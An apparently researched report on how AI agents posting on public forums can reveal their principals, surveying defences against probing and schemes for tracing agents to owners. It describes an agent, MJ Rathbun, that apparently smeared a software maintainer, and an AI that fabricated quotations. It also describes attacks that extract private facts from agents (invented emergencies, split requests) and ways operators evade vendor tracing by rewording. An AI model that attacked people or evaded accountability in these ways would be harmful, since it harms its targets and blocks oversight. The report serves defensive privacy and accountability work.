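Some traces identify only the software or its vendor. Web requests normally include a user agent, a short text naming the program that sent the request. OpenAI publishes the names its crawlers use and the internet addresses they come from. A name alone is weak evidence, because anyone can copy it. GreyNoise, a security company, recorded traffic under six crawler names belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and none of it came from the addresses those companies publish.

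Willison (2025) found in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent* that ChatGPT's agent identifies itself in the headers of its web requests, which name chatgpt.com and include a signature. The signature makes the headers harder to forge, but they identify the vendor, not the principal.

The checklist below sorts the traces by who can change them. An agent with full access to a computer could also change some of the settings listed under the principal, but she shouldn't rely on it to do so.

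| Controlled by | Trace | What it can reveal | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Remarks about the time, its schedule or new orders | Time zone and interventions | Posts and comments |
| Agent | Links it opens and forms it fills in | Its internet address and what it was looking for | Browsing history |
| Agent | Hidden details in files it uploads | Author's name, device or place | The files as published |
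| Principal | Scheduled jobs | Local mornings and clock changes | The schedule and its time zone |
| Principal | Approvals, corrections and restarts | Waking hours and days off | Delays and sudden changes of behaviour |
| Principal | Settings for code commits | Time zone, name and email address | A test commit |
| Principal | Handle, picture and registration address | Links to her other accounts | Where else each one appears |
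| Principal | The agent's internet connection | Home, employer or hosting company | The address a website sees |
| Principal | Her own visits to the agent's threads | Her home or workplace network | Which devices she uses to read them |
| Neither | Software names and signatures in web requests | The vendor | A recorded request |
| Neither | The forum's database and logs | Owner, linked accounts and private messages | What the forum collects, and its history of leaks |
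| Neither | The vendor's billing and usage records | Payer's name and the text produced | How long the vendor keeps them |
| Neither | Logs and copies on other sites | Pages requested and deleted posts | Search engines and archives |

"Neither" means that nobody on the principal's side can delete or correct the record once it exists, but she can still decide how much goes into it, for example by choosing which email address to register. Records on other sites can also be more public than she expects. Nolan reports that a statistics page at Vanderbilt University copied agents' queries and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read.

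The assessor can test the agent's connection by having the agent open a page on a server the assessor controls. The server's log then shows the IP address, software name and signature that any other site would receive. If the agent runs on the principal's own computer, the IP address may belong to her home or workplace. A forum member with a website could obtain it by posting a link that the agent follows.

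To test the timing, the assessor can give someone the times of the agent's posts and of the comments it answered, without the text, and ask them to guess the time zone. If the principal fears her employer, that person should also try to match the times to one of several volunteers' rotas. The assessor should repeat the test for a period in which the principal left the agent alone. If the guesses were much better when she was involved, her interventions are exposing her, but if they were equally good both times, the schedule or the computer is more likely to be the source of the leak. At least one run should span a clock change, which the assessor can simulate by altering the date on a test machine.

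## Protections that do not rely on the agent's judgement

Instructing an agent to withhold information leaves the decision to the model, and models sometimes decided wrongly in most of the questioning tests. A principal can instead limit what the agent can read, check what it writes before anyone else sees it, and remove personal details from whatever passes the check. Limiting what the agent can read is the strongest of these protections because it works however skilled the prober is.

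### Facts the agent never had

A model's text depends on its weights, its context and chance. The weights are the same for everyone who uses that model. If two principals gave their agents identical files, tools and tasks, the agents' posts would therefore follow the same probabilities, and no prober could tell from the text which agent was whose. Information theory has a general version of this, called the data processing inequality:

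information about the principal in the posts ≤ information about the principal in the context

For this purpose, the context includes the agent's tasks and anything private it can look up.

The nurse can enforce her limit, that at least 50 of the hospital's 600 nurses must still fit everything the account has published, by restricting what the agent's files say about her. Suppose the files say that she works nights and has over ten years' experience, but contain nothing else that sets her apart. About 75 nurses would fit even if a prober extracted every word. The agent can't reveal that she has a young child if it doesn't know. It might invent a child, but it would be just as likely to do so for any other nurse, so the prober would learn nothing about her from it.

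A principal who wants to stay anonymous needs a second agent that shares nothing with her personal assistant. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) warns that a shared memory file or a reused browser session can leak information between users whose chats look separate. The warning is about labs and households, but it applies equally to one person with two agents.

An agent that needs some private facts for its tasks is harder to protect. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the work between two models. The first reads the user's task and full profile and selects the facts the task requires. The second talks to outsiders and sees only that selection. Outsiders can't persuade the first model to release more because their messages never reach it. If the second model needs another fact, it has to ask the user.

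In tests with invented profiles and tasks such as booking a restaurant table, an ordinary agent running on Gemini Ultra protected 94.4% of the private facts from plain questions but only 45.2% from questions with an invented emergency, such as an alien invasion. The two-model design protected 96.7% in the emergencies, but it gave outsiders fewer of the facts they legitimately needed (88.7%, down from 98.9%).

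The selecting model did badly at withholding the user's name, the fact that matters most here. In a harder version of the test, it left out the name in only 63% of the cases where the task didn't need it, compared with an average of 90% for all private facts. Bagdasarian and colleagues also note that a model can guess a missing name from an email address. When the model knew only the general area of a task, such as "recommendations", average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. An instruction to "take part in the forum" is at least as vague. A forum agent needs so few facts that its principal can select them by hand.

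Later designs apply the same idea at other points. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes irrelevant private content from a screen before it reaches a remote model. *ToolMinimize* (2026) strips unnecessary personal data from each request to an outside tool before the request runs. Both still have to work out what a task requires, which *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem in data minimisation.

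Blocking an agent's access to private files protects them better than asking the agent to leave them alone. In *PrivacySkills*, Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 55 tasks that each required one missing fact. The agent could ask the user, check a public page or open a confidential account, and all three gave the same answer. Five open-weight models opened the confidential account in 30% of successful runs on average, and in 45% when the user was unavailable, as a forum agent's principal often is. An instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the 30% average by about one percentage point. Adding labels that rated each source's intrusiveness roughly halved the average, but an agent without the password would have opened none of those accounts.

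### What a fresh agent still learns

The agent's tasks are part of its context and can also identify the principal. An agent told to follow news about one hospital's children's ward will reveal that interest even if its profile is blank. The nurse could broaden the task to staffing disputes across the whole country, but a colleague may still recognise any arguments she supplies.

A clean memory also tends to fill up again. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users who each had 80 sessions with an assistant. When the assistant could consult its memory, it brought up something from an earlier session in 38.1% of its responses, often as an assumption. Users usually confirmed it or let it pass, and the assistant then recorded it more firmly. In one case, the assistant based an assumption on a user's earlier remark about changing shifts, and the user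 confirmed it and added a new detail. By the later sessions, a model could infer more about the users from these records than from those of assistants that had not consulted their memory.

The study measured what the records revealed, not what the assistants published, but it shows how a forum agent could gradually build a profile of its principal that nobody gave it. If the nurse writes "I'll read your draft after my shift", the agent may note her working hours. To limit this, she can give instructions without explaining them and regularly reset the agent's memory to the version she approved.

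### Checking what the agent is about to say

A guard model is a second model that reads each outgoing message and blocks those that break a rule. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with its own design, Contextualized Defense Instructing, in which the second model reads incoming messages and advises the agent before it writes, for example to decline a request for someone's credit score.

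Each test scenario had three agents. The first gave the second personal information, only some of which was appropriate to share, and the third tried to get it from the second. The researchers used 15 scenarios to improve the defences and 100 new ones to test them. On the 15, a standard privacy instruction protected 48.1% of the private items at first, and 11.8% once the attackers had refined their tactics. The researchers then rewrote the instruction, trained the guard and the adviser on conversations in which private items had leaked, and let the attackers look for new weaknesses in each improved defence.

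| Defence, after improvement | Private items protected, new scenarios | Appropriate items shared, new scenarios | Private items protected, renewed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 8.8% |
| Instruction | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Guard model | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Contextualized Defense Instructing | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

The 94.2% figure applies to requesters who hadn't refined their tactics. When requesters attacked again with refined tactics on the original 15 scenarios, about one in five private items still leaked. The method also depends on the agent following a second model's advice, and nothing blocks a disclosure if the agent ignores it.

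A guard model is a real barrier because a message it blocks is never sent. It scored badly on sharing because the agent received only an error, tried again and eventually gave up. A hidden principal can accept that, since losing a forum post does her little harm. More worryingly, the guard failed to catch slightly reworded requests, such as one for an event's title instead of its details. Before training, it also tended to treat information as safe to share because it had reached the agent without being blocked.

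The guard might make fewer such mistakes if it compared each draft with the principal's written rule and ignored all of the conversation except the comment that the agent is answering. It needs that comment because it cannot tell what a reply such as "Yes, that's right" discloses without knowing the question.

A filter can only block the private information it detects. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested filters on messages between cooperating agents. Their filter, which removed a private value only if the recipient wasn't entitled to it, reduced unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25%. Removing every detected value, whoever the recipient was, reduced disclosure only slightly further, to 28.3%, and destroyed most of the content of legitimate messages. The detector had missed 95.5% of the disclosures that remained under the first filter. A principal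 therefore gains more from a better detector that has a full list of her private facts than from removing more of what it detects.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, look for signs of probing inside the model. As a model reads a message, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find a direction in those numbers that separates attempts to get forbidden facts from harmless questions. During a conversation, the filter adds up how far each new message moves the model in that direction:

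Cₜ = (a₁ − a₀)·w + (a₂ − a₁)·w + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)·w

Here *a* is the model's internal state after each message and *w* is the suspicious direction. If C rises above a threshold, the filter stops the agent before it replies. Ten harmless questions can together trigger the filter even if none of them would alone.

The researchers tested NeuroFilter and Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, on the earlier study's insurance scenario, in which an adaptive questioner had usually obtained a patient's family medical history. NeuroFilter caught every attack, while Llama Guard missed 65% of them and flagged every harmless conversation. On a separate set of attacks that split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, NeuroFilter's accuracy peaked above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

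The perfect score comes from at most 40 attacks, so the true miss rate could be as high as 7%. The published false alarm rate of 0.05% is also hard to believe, because one false alarm among at most 40 harmless conversations would be at least 2.5%. The figure may be a fraction mislabelled as a percentage, in which case the rate would be 5%.

For most principals, the practical limits matter more. The filter needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of Claude or GPT don't have. It also needs separate training for each setting, since the "suspicious" directions for insurance and scheduling were almost unrelated. It examines only what people send to the agent, so it can't catch a fact the agent volunteers.

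It doesn't keep a record of disclosures either. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel, leaving C = (aₜ − a₀)·w, which compares only the model's current state with its state at the start of the conversation. C also starts again at zero when a prober returns in a new conversation.

### A running record of disclosures

The nurse's rule lets the agent mention her young child only if it hasn't already published both that she works nights and that she has over ten years' experience. If it has, a checker that sees only the draft about the child will still approve it, because it calculates that 100 of the 600 nurses fit the draft. Only about 12 fit both the draft and what the account has already published.

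Limits on individual messages can't solve this. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows this formally for a chain of agents, where each agent can stay within its own limit while the chain as a whole leaks much more. In the nurse's case, a checker that allowed one bit per post would let the account reveal the 9.2 bits needed to identify her within ten posts.

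A checker with a running record would handle each draft in four steps:

1. A model lists every fact about the principal that the draft states or implies.
2. A program removes the facts that are already in the record, since repeating them usually adds nothing.
3. For each new fact, the checker estimates how many of the remaining candidates it fits.
4. The program blocks the draft if too few would remain, and otherwise publishes it and updates the record.

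The third step is the least certain. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) describes a method in which a model breaks a text into personal attributes, estimates how common each one is, and combines these estimates to work out roughly how many people match the text. On texts with four or more attributes, this worked significantly better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But it relies on the model's knowledge of population statistics, which is of little use for one hospital's night staff, so the nurse would have to enter the share of staff with each attribute herself.

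*PlanTwin* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that tracks disclosure in a similar way. It lets a remote model plan work on private files while seeing only abstract descriptions of them. The designers assigned estimated points to each kind of detail, such as 0.5 for a file's general type and 3 for its relationship to another file. These points don't correspond to bits. A local program adds up the points for each file and blocks further releases once the total would exceed a limit. The system protects files from a remote model, so its results don't show how well such a limit would protect a person from forum readers.

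The program should do the arithmetic, because models vary greatly in how well they use such a record. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, had an attacker question several agents whose separate, harmless tables revealed something private when combined. The agents already knew which combinations were sensitive. When they also received the history of past queries, GPT-5 stopped the attacker in 92.1% of the sensitive scenarios, up from 75.9%, but Qwen3-32B fell from 35.8% to 29.8%. When the agents pooled their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, all three models tested stopped the attacker in 86% to 90% of these scenarios.

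The checker also has to treat invented facts like true ones. Suppose the agent doesn't know the nurse's ward and names a random one in each of several posts. If the checker blocks only the correct ward, every ward that appears is one where she doesn't work, so the posts narrow down where she does, as truthful denials of seven cities reveal the eighth. The checker should therefore block any statement about her ward.

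### Rewriting and human approval

Some drafts need only a small change. For example, a rewriting model could replace "on our intensive care ward" with "at work" and keep the argument intact. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) optimises such rewriting so that more people fit the remaining traits.

In the PlanTwin tests, replacing details with broad categories protected more than deleting recognisable identifiers did. A redaction program that searched for patterns such as email addresses and passwords let through 16.5% of the sensitive items, while PlanTwin's categories let through none. With one planning model, the quality score was 0.81, compared with 0.84 when the same model had full access. Having an AI rewrite the principal's text hides much of her style, but leaves her subjects and opinions recognisable.

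As protection approaches 100%, it also blocks more harmless information. When Wen and colleagues trained their adviser only to protect private items, it protected 97.4% of them instead of 94.2%, but the share of appropriate items that got through fell from 80.6% to 48.0%. In the study by Patil and colleagues, telling agents to think about what a questioner might be trying to learn stopped 89% to 97% of the sensitive inferences, but only 53% to 62% of the harmless inferences succeeded, compared with 64% to 69% when the agents only reasoned step by step.

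A person can also approve each post. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how OpenClaw can hold a high-risk action until someone authorises it, but does not measure how many mistakes people catch. The principal will recognise clues that a program would miss, but she will also get tired. If she catches nine disclosures in ten, an agent with the 14% disclosure rate measured on Moltbook would still reveal something in 1.4% of its posts, and the chance of at least one disclosure in 100 posts would be 76%.

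She can measure her own accuracy by having someone slip drafts with known disclosures into the queue. The software can release approved posts at preset times so that the timing of her approvals doesn't reveal when she is awake.

### The risk over a hundred posts

Suppose a checker catches half of the disclosures before the principal reads the drafts, and she catches nine in ten of the rest. Together they reduce the 14% rate twentyfold, to 0.7%. If posts are independent, the chance of at least one disclosure in *n* posts is:

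1 − (1 − 0.007)ⁿ

For 100 posts, this is about 50%. Reducing it to 5% would require a rate of about 0.05%, or one disclosure in 2,000 posts.

A twentyfold reduction is already optimistic. Contextualized Defense Instructing achieved an elevenfold reduction in the share of private items leaked on new scenarios, and between four- and fivefold under attack. The filter tested by Ogundoyin and Ikram achieved a little over threefold. AirGapAgent, which withholds the facts, came closest, with about seventeenfold under attack. Combining two checks multiplies their effects only if they miss different things, and a tired reader may well overlook the same subtle hints as a model.

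The average risk can be much lower than 50% if the leaks are concentrated in a few agents. If one agent in 20 still leaks in 14% of its posts and the others never leak, the average rate is also 0.7%, but only about 5% of agents disclose anything in 100 posts. A leaky agent is almost certain to disclose something about its principal in that many posts. Testing an agent on 30 posts would detect a leak about 99% of the time if it is one of the leaky agents, but only 19% of the time if it leaks at a steady rate of 0.7%.

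Disclosures by one agent can also come in bursts, for example when a fact enters its memory and it repeats the fact until someone notices. If each burst covers five posts, an average disclosure rate of 0.7% of posts means 0.14 bursts per 100 posts, and the chance of at least one burst in 100 posts is about 13%.

One disclosure doesn't necessarily identify anyone. If the agent had published nothing else that set the nurse apart, a fact true of one colleague in eight would narrow the 600 to 75. Three such facts, if independent, would leave about one. At a steady disclosure rate of 0.7% per post, the chance of three or more disclosures in 100 posts is about 3%, and some of them might repeat the same fact. But her name or ward could identify her in a single post, so withholding those facts from the agent protects her more than slightly lowering the average rate would.

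### Which protection works against whom

In the table, "measured" means that an experiment tested the protection against a similar prober, though no experiment tested an agent hiding its principal on a public forum. "Reasoned" means that only argument, not an experiment, supports the protection.

| Protection | Passive reader | Questioner | Investigator with web search | Holder of a candidate list | Party with account records |
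|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding facts from the agent | Reasoned: it has nothing to disclose | Measured by Bagdasarian and colleagues, one question at a time | Indirect evidence: film fans with less overlap were harder to match | Reasoned, but subjects and opinions remain | No help |
| Separate machine and accounts | Reasoned: private work stays out of posts | Reasoned: it has no private files to open | One case: MJ Rathbun's operator stayed unnamed | Reasoned, if no account names overlap | Little help: payment records remain |
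| Guard model or adviser | Reasoned: a guard can check every post, but the adviser responds to incoming messages | Measured by Wen and colleagues, much weaker under attack | Reasoned: fewer facts to search for | Reasoned, but it misses combinations | No help |
| Filter on internal activity | No help | Measured by Das and Fioretto in small tests | No help unless they also question the agent | No help unless they also question the agent | No help |
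| Running record | Reasoned | Measured by Patil and colleagues on invented tables, with mixed results | Reasoned, but shares are hard to estimate | Reasoned: the principal can estimate shares for a known group | No help |
| Rewriting | Reasoned for facts | Reasoned for facts | Measured for style: models named fewer authors | Measured for style: many authors remained identifiable | No help |
| Human approval | Reasoned | Reasoned | Reasoned | Reasoned: she knows what colleagues would recognise | No help |

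## Who should still be able to identify the principal

No change to the agent does much to protect its principal from a party with account records. That is a serious weakness if a hospital wants to find out which nurse embarrassed it, but those records may be the only recourse for someone an agent has defamed. Before promising anonymity, an assessor therefore has to decide which parties it should protect the principal from.

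### The case for anonymity

A nurse who reports that a ward is dangerously short of staff risks her job, and she can't become anonymous again once her name is public. The people who know most about a failing institution often depend on it for their living, and many would stay silent if they had to sign everything they wrote. Readers lose little by not knowing the nurse's name, because they can check her claim against rotas and inspection reports.

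A dissident's adversary is the state, so a promise that only a court can order his identification does not protect him if the courts take instructions from the government.

Someone whose agent asks a forum about an HIV test or a relapse into drinking isn't accusing anyone, and forum members can answer just as well without knowing the person's name. An employer or insurer who learned the name could use the information against that person for years.

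Most people who run agents never chose to be public. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* that individuals and small firms have an interest in not showing their legal identity to every platform and trading partner, because online intermediaries have repeatedly exploited that knowledge. Exposure is also riskier than it used to be, because an agent can now turn a name into a long dossier for $100 or less.

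The US Supreme Court accepted much of this reasoning in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and Ohio had fined her $100. The Court ruled that the state could not ban such leaflets merely because they were unsigned. Today, a well-known writer may need an agent to publish such a leaflet unrecognised, because the strongest models can often identify the author of a human-written text from that text alone.

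### The case for traceability

Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom the agent MJ Rathbun attacked, argues the opposite from experience. When the news site Ars Technica covered the attack, it published quotations attributed to him that an AI had made up. He thinks accountability worked in that case, because the site admitted the error and apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to be angry with. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on the agent, which, he writes in The Shamblog, is "ephemeral, editable, and can be endlessly duplicated".

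He argues that it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack. If the operator did, anyone can now run a smear campaign without being caught. If not, the software, without being told to, attacked a person who was in its way. He was unusually well prepared and had the time and skill to publish his own account the same day, but he doubts that the next thousand targets will be as prepared. He wants rules on AI identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

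He et al. make the legal version of this argument. Monitoring an agent closely, giving it a public reputation and restricting what it can do are all useful, but none of them compensates a person the agent has defrauded. To seek compensation, the victim needs a defendant, which requires a reliable way to trace the harmful act to a specific person or company.

Tracing can also help principals who meant no harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce customer cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. Its operator may not know about the harassment and would probably want to.

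The two cases conflict because the same post can fall under both. A hospital may call the nurse's post defamatory, and an operator may call a smear fair criticism. Reading the post seldom shows which description is right, so it matters who decides, on what evidence, and who learns the name.

### From a harmful post to a customer account

Chocron and colleagues note that the evidence is split between the victim and the model vendor. The victim sees what the agent did but not which account paid for the model. The vendor has records of every account's model calls but can't tell which of millions of sessions caused the harm. Investigators can already link the harm to an account in a single case, using platform records, payment trails and court orders. The researchers worry that agents will cause harm faster than anyone can investigate it that way.

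Their method relies on a canary, a distinctive piece of content that the agent will read and pass to its model. An authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim:

1. The authority puts the canary where the agent will read it, for example an invented reference code in a message to the agent.
2. It notes when the agent read the message and sends the vendor the code and a narrow time window.
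3. The vendor searches the sessions active in that window for the code.
4. The vendor finds the account behind the matching session. It can then warn the operator or suspend the account itself, or pass the result to the authority for an investigation or legal proceedings.

The agent's discretion is irrelevant, because nobody asks it anything. The operator need not cooperate either, or even know about the search.

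If the agent starts the conversation and can't be contacted, the authority has to predict where the agent will go next and leave canaries there. A wrong prediction produces no match, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

In the tests, exact codes worked almost perfectly against operators who weren't trying to hide. The vendor's search recovered every code planted in conversations and in the web servers that a hacking agent attacked. But an operator can defeat the search by having another program reword everything before it reaches the model.

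For such operators, the researchers use properties of meaning and style that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the way a page is organised. Many sessions share any one property, so the authority secretly picks several from a long list, and the vendor looks for sessions with most of them. If each property occurs independently in 12% of ordinary conversations, only about 1.4% of those conversations have at least three of five chosen properties.

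The table shows the results with five properties. For the "targeted rewriting" column, the operator knew the full list of possible properties but not which five the authority had chosen.

| Setting | Properties needed for a match | Marked sessions found | After rewording | After targeted rewriting | Ordinary sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
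| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to innocent customers. If 10,000 sessions are active in the window, a false match rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong sessions along with the right one. Requiring six of nine properties to match lowers the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong sessions, but the search then finds only 79% of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the output as a ranked list for people to review. The authority could also repeat the process with a new secret choice. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two of the 10,000 sessions would match by chance both times at the 1.5% rate.

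An operator who knows the method can also discard any message that contains too many of the listed properties. In the nine-property test, this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations. That loss would ruin a customer service agent or a scam, but it would have little effect on an agent that is meant to publish attacks and can ignore most replies.

On a public forum, every agent that reads the thread passes the canary to its own model, so the vendor would have to check which of those sessions also wrote the offending post. If the vendor still has the post's exact wording in its records, it could search for that directly, without a canary. Canaries are more useful when the operator rewrites the agent's output, or when the harm comes from an action rather than a text.

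The evidence comes from the laboratory. The conversations were synthetic, no commercial vendor took part, and the marked web and hacking sessions were longer than the ordinary ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The method also has limits that better tests wouldn't remove:

- It can't reach a model that runs on the principal's own machine. Shambaugh makes the same point about the large AI companies' safeguards.
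- It needs records. A victim who complains after the vendor has deleted them gets nothing.
- It finds an account, which may be in a false name or belong to someone whose password was stolen.
- An operator who switches between vendors, as MJ Rathbun's did, forces the authority to ask each of them.

A whistleblower should worry most about the definition of an authority, which includes platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure providers as well as the police. The vendor must check that each request has a legitimate basis and keep a record of it, but does not tell the operator about the request. If a hospital persuaded a forum's abuse team that the nurse's post was harassment, it could start a search that she would never hear of. Whether the hospital then learned her name would depend on the vendor.

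### A name split between two agencies

Much of the industry wants to avoid such searches by tying every agent to a known person from the start. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026), for example, proposes cryptographic credentials that bind an agent's actions to a responsible human. He et al. describe a Chinese state system that also verifies the person but hides the name from everyone the agent deals with, a method they call split-knowledge binding.

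The person first proves her identity to the Ministry of Public Security with a face scan. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a government data agency, a reference number for her but not her name. She then registers each of her agents with the Center under that number. When a forum or shop demands verification, the agent presents a cryptographic proof that it belongs to some verified person.

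| Holder | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's name | Any record of her agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number and her agents | Her name |
| China Internet Network Information Center | The agents' public addresses | Any link to a person |
| Forums, shops and other services | Proof that each agent has a verified owner, and a log of its calls | The reference number and her name |

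To trace an agent, a legal authority orders the State Information Center to provide the agent's reference number, then orders the ministry to identify whose number it is. Only that authority ever has both answers, so a thief or corrupt official at either agency could not connect an agent to a name. Services have no names to leak or sell. A forum with an ordinary list of email addresses, such as the one Moltbook exposed, offers neither protection.

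The weaknesses that He and colleagues concede are substantial:

- **The state can identify anyone.** Both agencies belong to one government. The barrier between them is legal, and no technical control refuses an improper order.
- **Oversight is weak.** Each agency can log only its own step, so no overseer can reconstruct a whole trace, and the system doesn't tell the person that it has happened.
- **Hired stand-ins work.** Someone can pay or coerce another person to pass the face scan once and then register any number of agents in that person's name. A trace then correctly leads to the wrong person.
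- **Victims can't trace anyone themselves.** They have to persuade the authorities to act.
- **Bans don't last.** A service that bans one agent can't recognise the next one from the same owner. The state can revoke all of a person's agents at once, but the rules for appeals are unsettled.

The system also does nothing about what an agent reveals in its posts, as its designers acknowledge.

He and colleagues are insiders. The lead author runs a company that co-developed the system and holds shares in the venture operating it, and several co-authors work for the institutions involved. They wrote before the launch, which was planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no measurements. Their openness about the flaws makes their description more credible, but it isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

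They also propose a test for when such a system is acceptable. If the main danger to principals comes from companies, it makes sense to hide names from companies while ensuring the state can still recover them. If the main danger is the state, people should control their own credentials. Where courts don't credibly restrain the authorities, nobody should build the system. They decline to say whether China passes this test.

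They admit that a cryptographic design would resist abuse better. It would divide the ability to identify someone among several parties, and a trace would require enough of them to take part. But in practice the state would probably appoint those parties too.

### What the law requires now

In the European Union, an agent generally has to say that it is an AI. Under Article 50(1) of the AI Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Later amendments delayed some duties, but according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the delay covers only the marking of generated content by systems already on the market.

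Whether the agent must also name its principal is less clear. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that agents must disclose both their artificial nature and "the person on whose behalf they are acting", and list bots on social networks among the systems covered. But the guidelines are not binding, their summary of Article 50 mentions no duty to name anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Naming the principal makes obvious sense when an agent signs a contract. When an agent argues on a forum, the better reading is that the law requires it to disclose that it is an AI but not to name its principal. A cautious provider may still follow the guidelines and build agents that name their principals, so an assessor should check the software for such a feature.

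The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, so it applies even if the principal is a private person. Deployers, the people and organisations that use a system, have a separate duty to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, so it probably wouldn't cover the nurse posting in her own time, but it could cover her union.

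In China, people who post AI-generated content have had to declare it since September 2025, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of the labelling rules has intensified. ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable customised humanlike agents shortly before rules on such services took effect on 15 July, according to Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*

None of this requires an agent to name its principal in public. He et al. say that joining the split-knowledge system is voluntary under present law, although a service could refuse agents that haven't joined. But China's Cybersecurity Law already makes platforms verify users' real identities before letting them post, so the principal is rarely anonymous to the platform or the state there.

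Chinese policy is moving towards more verification. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, reports that a national framework published in June includes a unified identity system for agents. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent promised verification mechanisms for agents in a self-regulatory pact, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

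The United States leaves much of this to the states. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A bot complies by disclosing that it is a bot. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose an AI when a consumer clearly asks, and requires people in some licensed professions to disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations. Neither law requires the agent to name its principal. States change such laws often, so the assessor should check the current law in the principal's state.

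| Place | Must the agent say it is an AI? | Must it name its principal? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, unless it is obvious | Not in the text of Article 50, but the non-binding guidelines say so |
| China | Posters must declare AI-generated content | Not in public, but platforms must verify their users |
| California | In effect, when it is selling or seeking votes | No |
| Utah | When a consumer asks, and in some professional settings | No |

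Companies have less freedom than individuals to stay anonymous. EU consumer law forbids traders from posing as consumers, so a company whose agent praises its products under an invented name could break the law even if the agent discloses that it is an AI.

### Whether anonymity and traceability can coexist

A person can be anonymous to the public and still traceable by a court. Pseudonymous forum accounts have long worked this way. This protects the nurse only if a judge examines the complaint before the nurse is identified.

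American courts have tests for deciding when to reveal an anonymous speaker's name. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court refused to let a company learn the name of an anonymous critic. It held that a company seeking a critic's name must try to notify the critic, identify the exact statements at issue and produce evidence for its claim. The judge must then weigh the strength of the case against the right to speak anonymously.

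Neither tracing scheme guarantees that the principal is notified before her name is released, but a canary search could allow for it. The search has to be secret, or the operator could switch vendors before it finishes. In a defamation case, secrecy matters much less once the vendor has found the account and preserved the records. The vendor could then notify the principal and wait for a court to rule before releasing her name.

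Often, nobody outside the vendor needs the principal's name. The victim of an attack mostly wants it to stop, and the vendor can warn the principal or suspend the account. The victim needs a name only to claim compensation or report a crime.

Under such an arrangement, the principal and the victim both have to trust the vendor and the court. The principal relies on the vendor to refuse informal requests and protect its records, and on the court to reject weak complaints. The victim relies on the vendor to keep records long enough and search them honestly, and on the court to act before the damage is done. Keeping records longer helps victims, but it also increases the harm if the records leak.

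Dividing the records between two institutions helps only if each makes its own judgement. Suppose each would wrongly grant one improper request in 20. If they decide independently, both will grant only one in 400, but if the second approves whatever the first has approved, the rate stays at one in 20. Two agencies that answer to the same government may be closer to the latter case.

A dissident can't accept this bargain, because the institutions he would have to trust are the ones he is hiding from. If he runs a model on his own machine, no vendor has records of his use, but the forum and the internet provider still have theirs. Fraudsters can use the same models, and no technical rule can reserve them for people with a good reason to hide. If society allows people to run these models privately, some victims will never find out who harmed them, but preventing it would expose the people with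 the strongest claim to anonymity.
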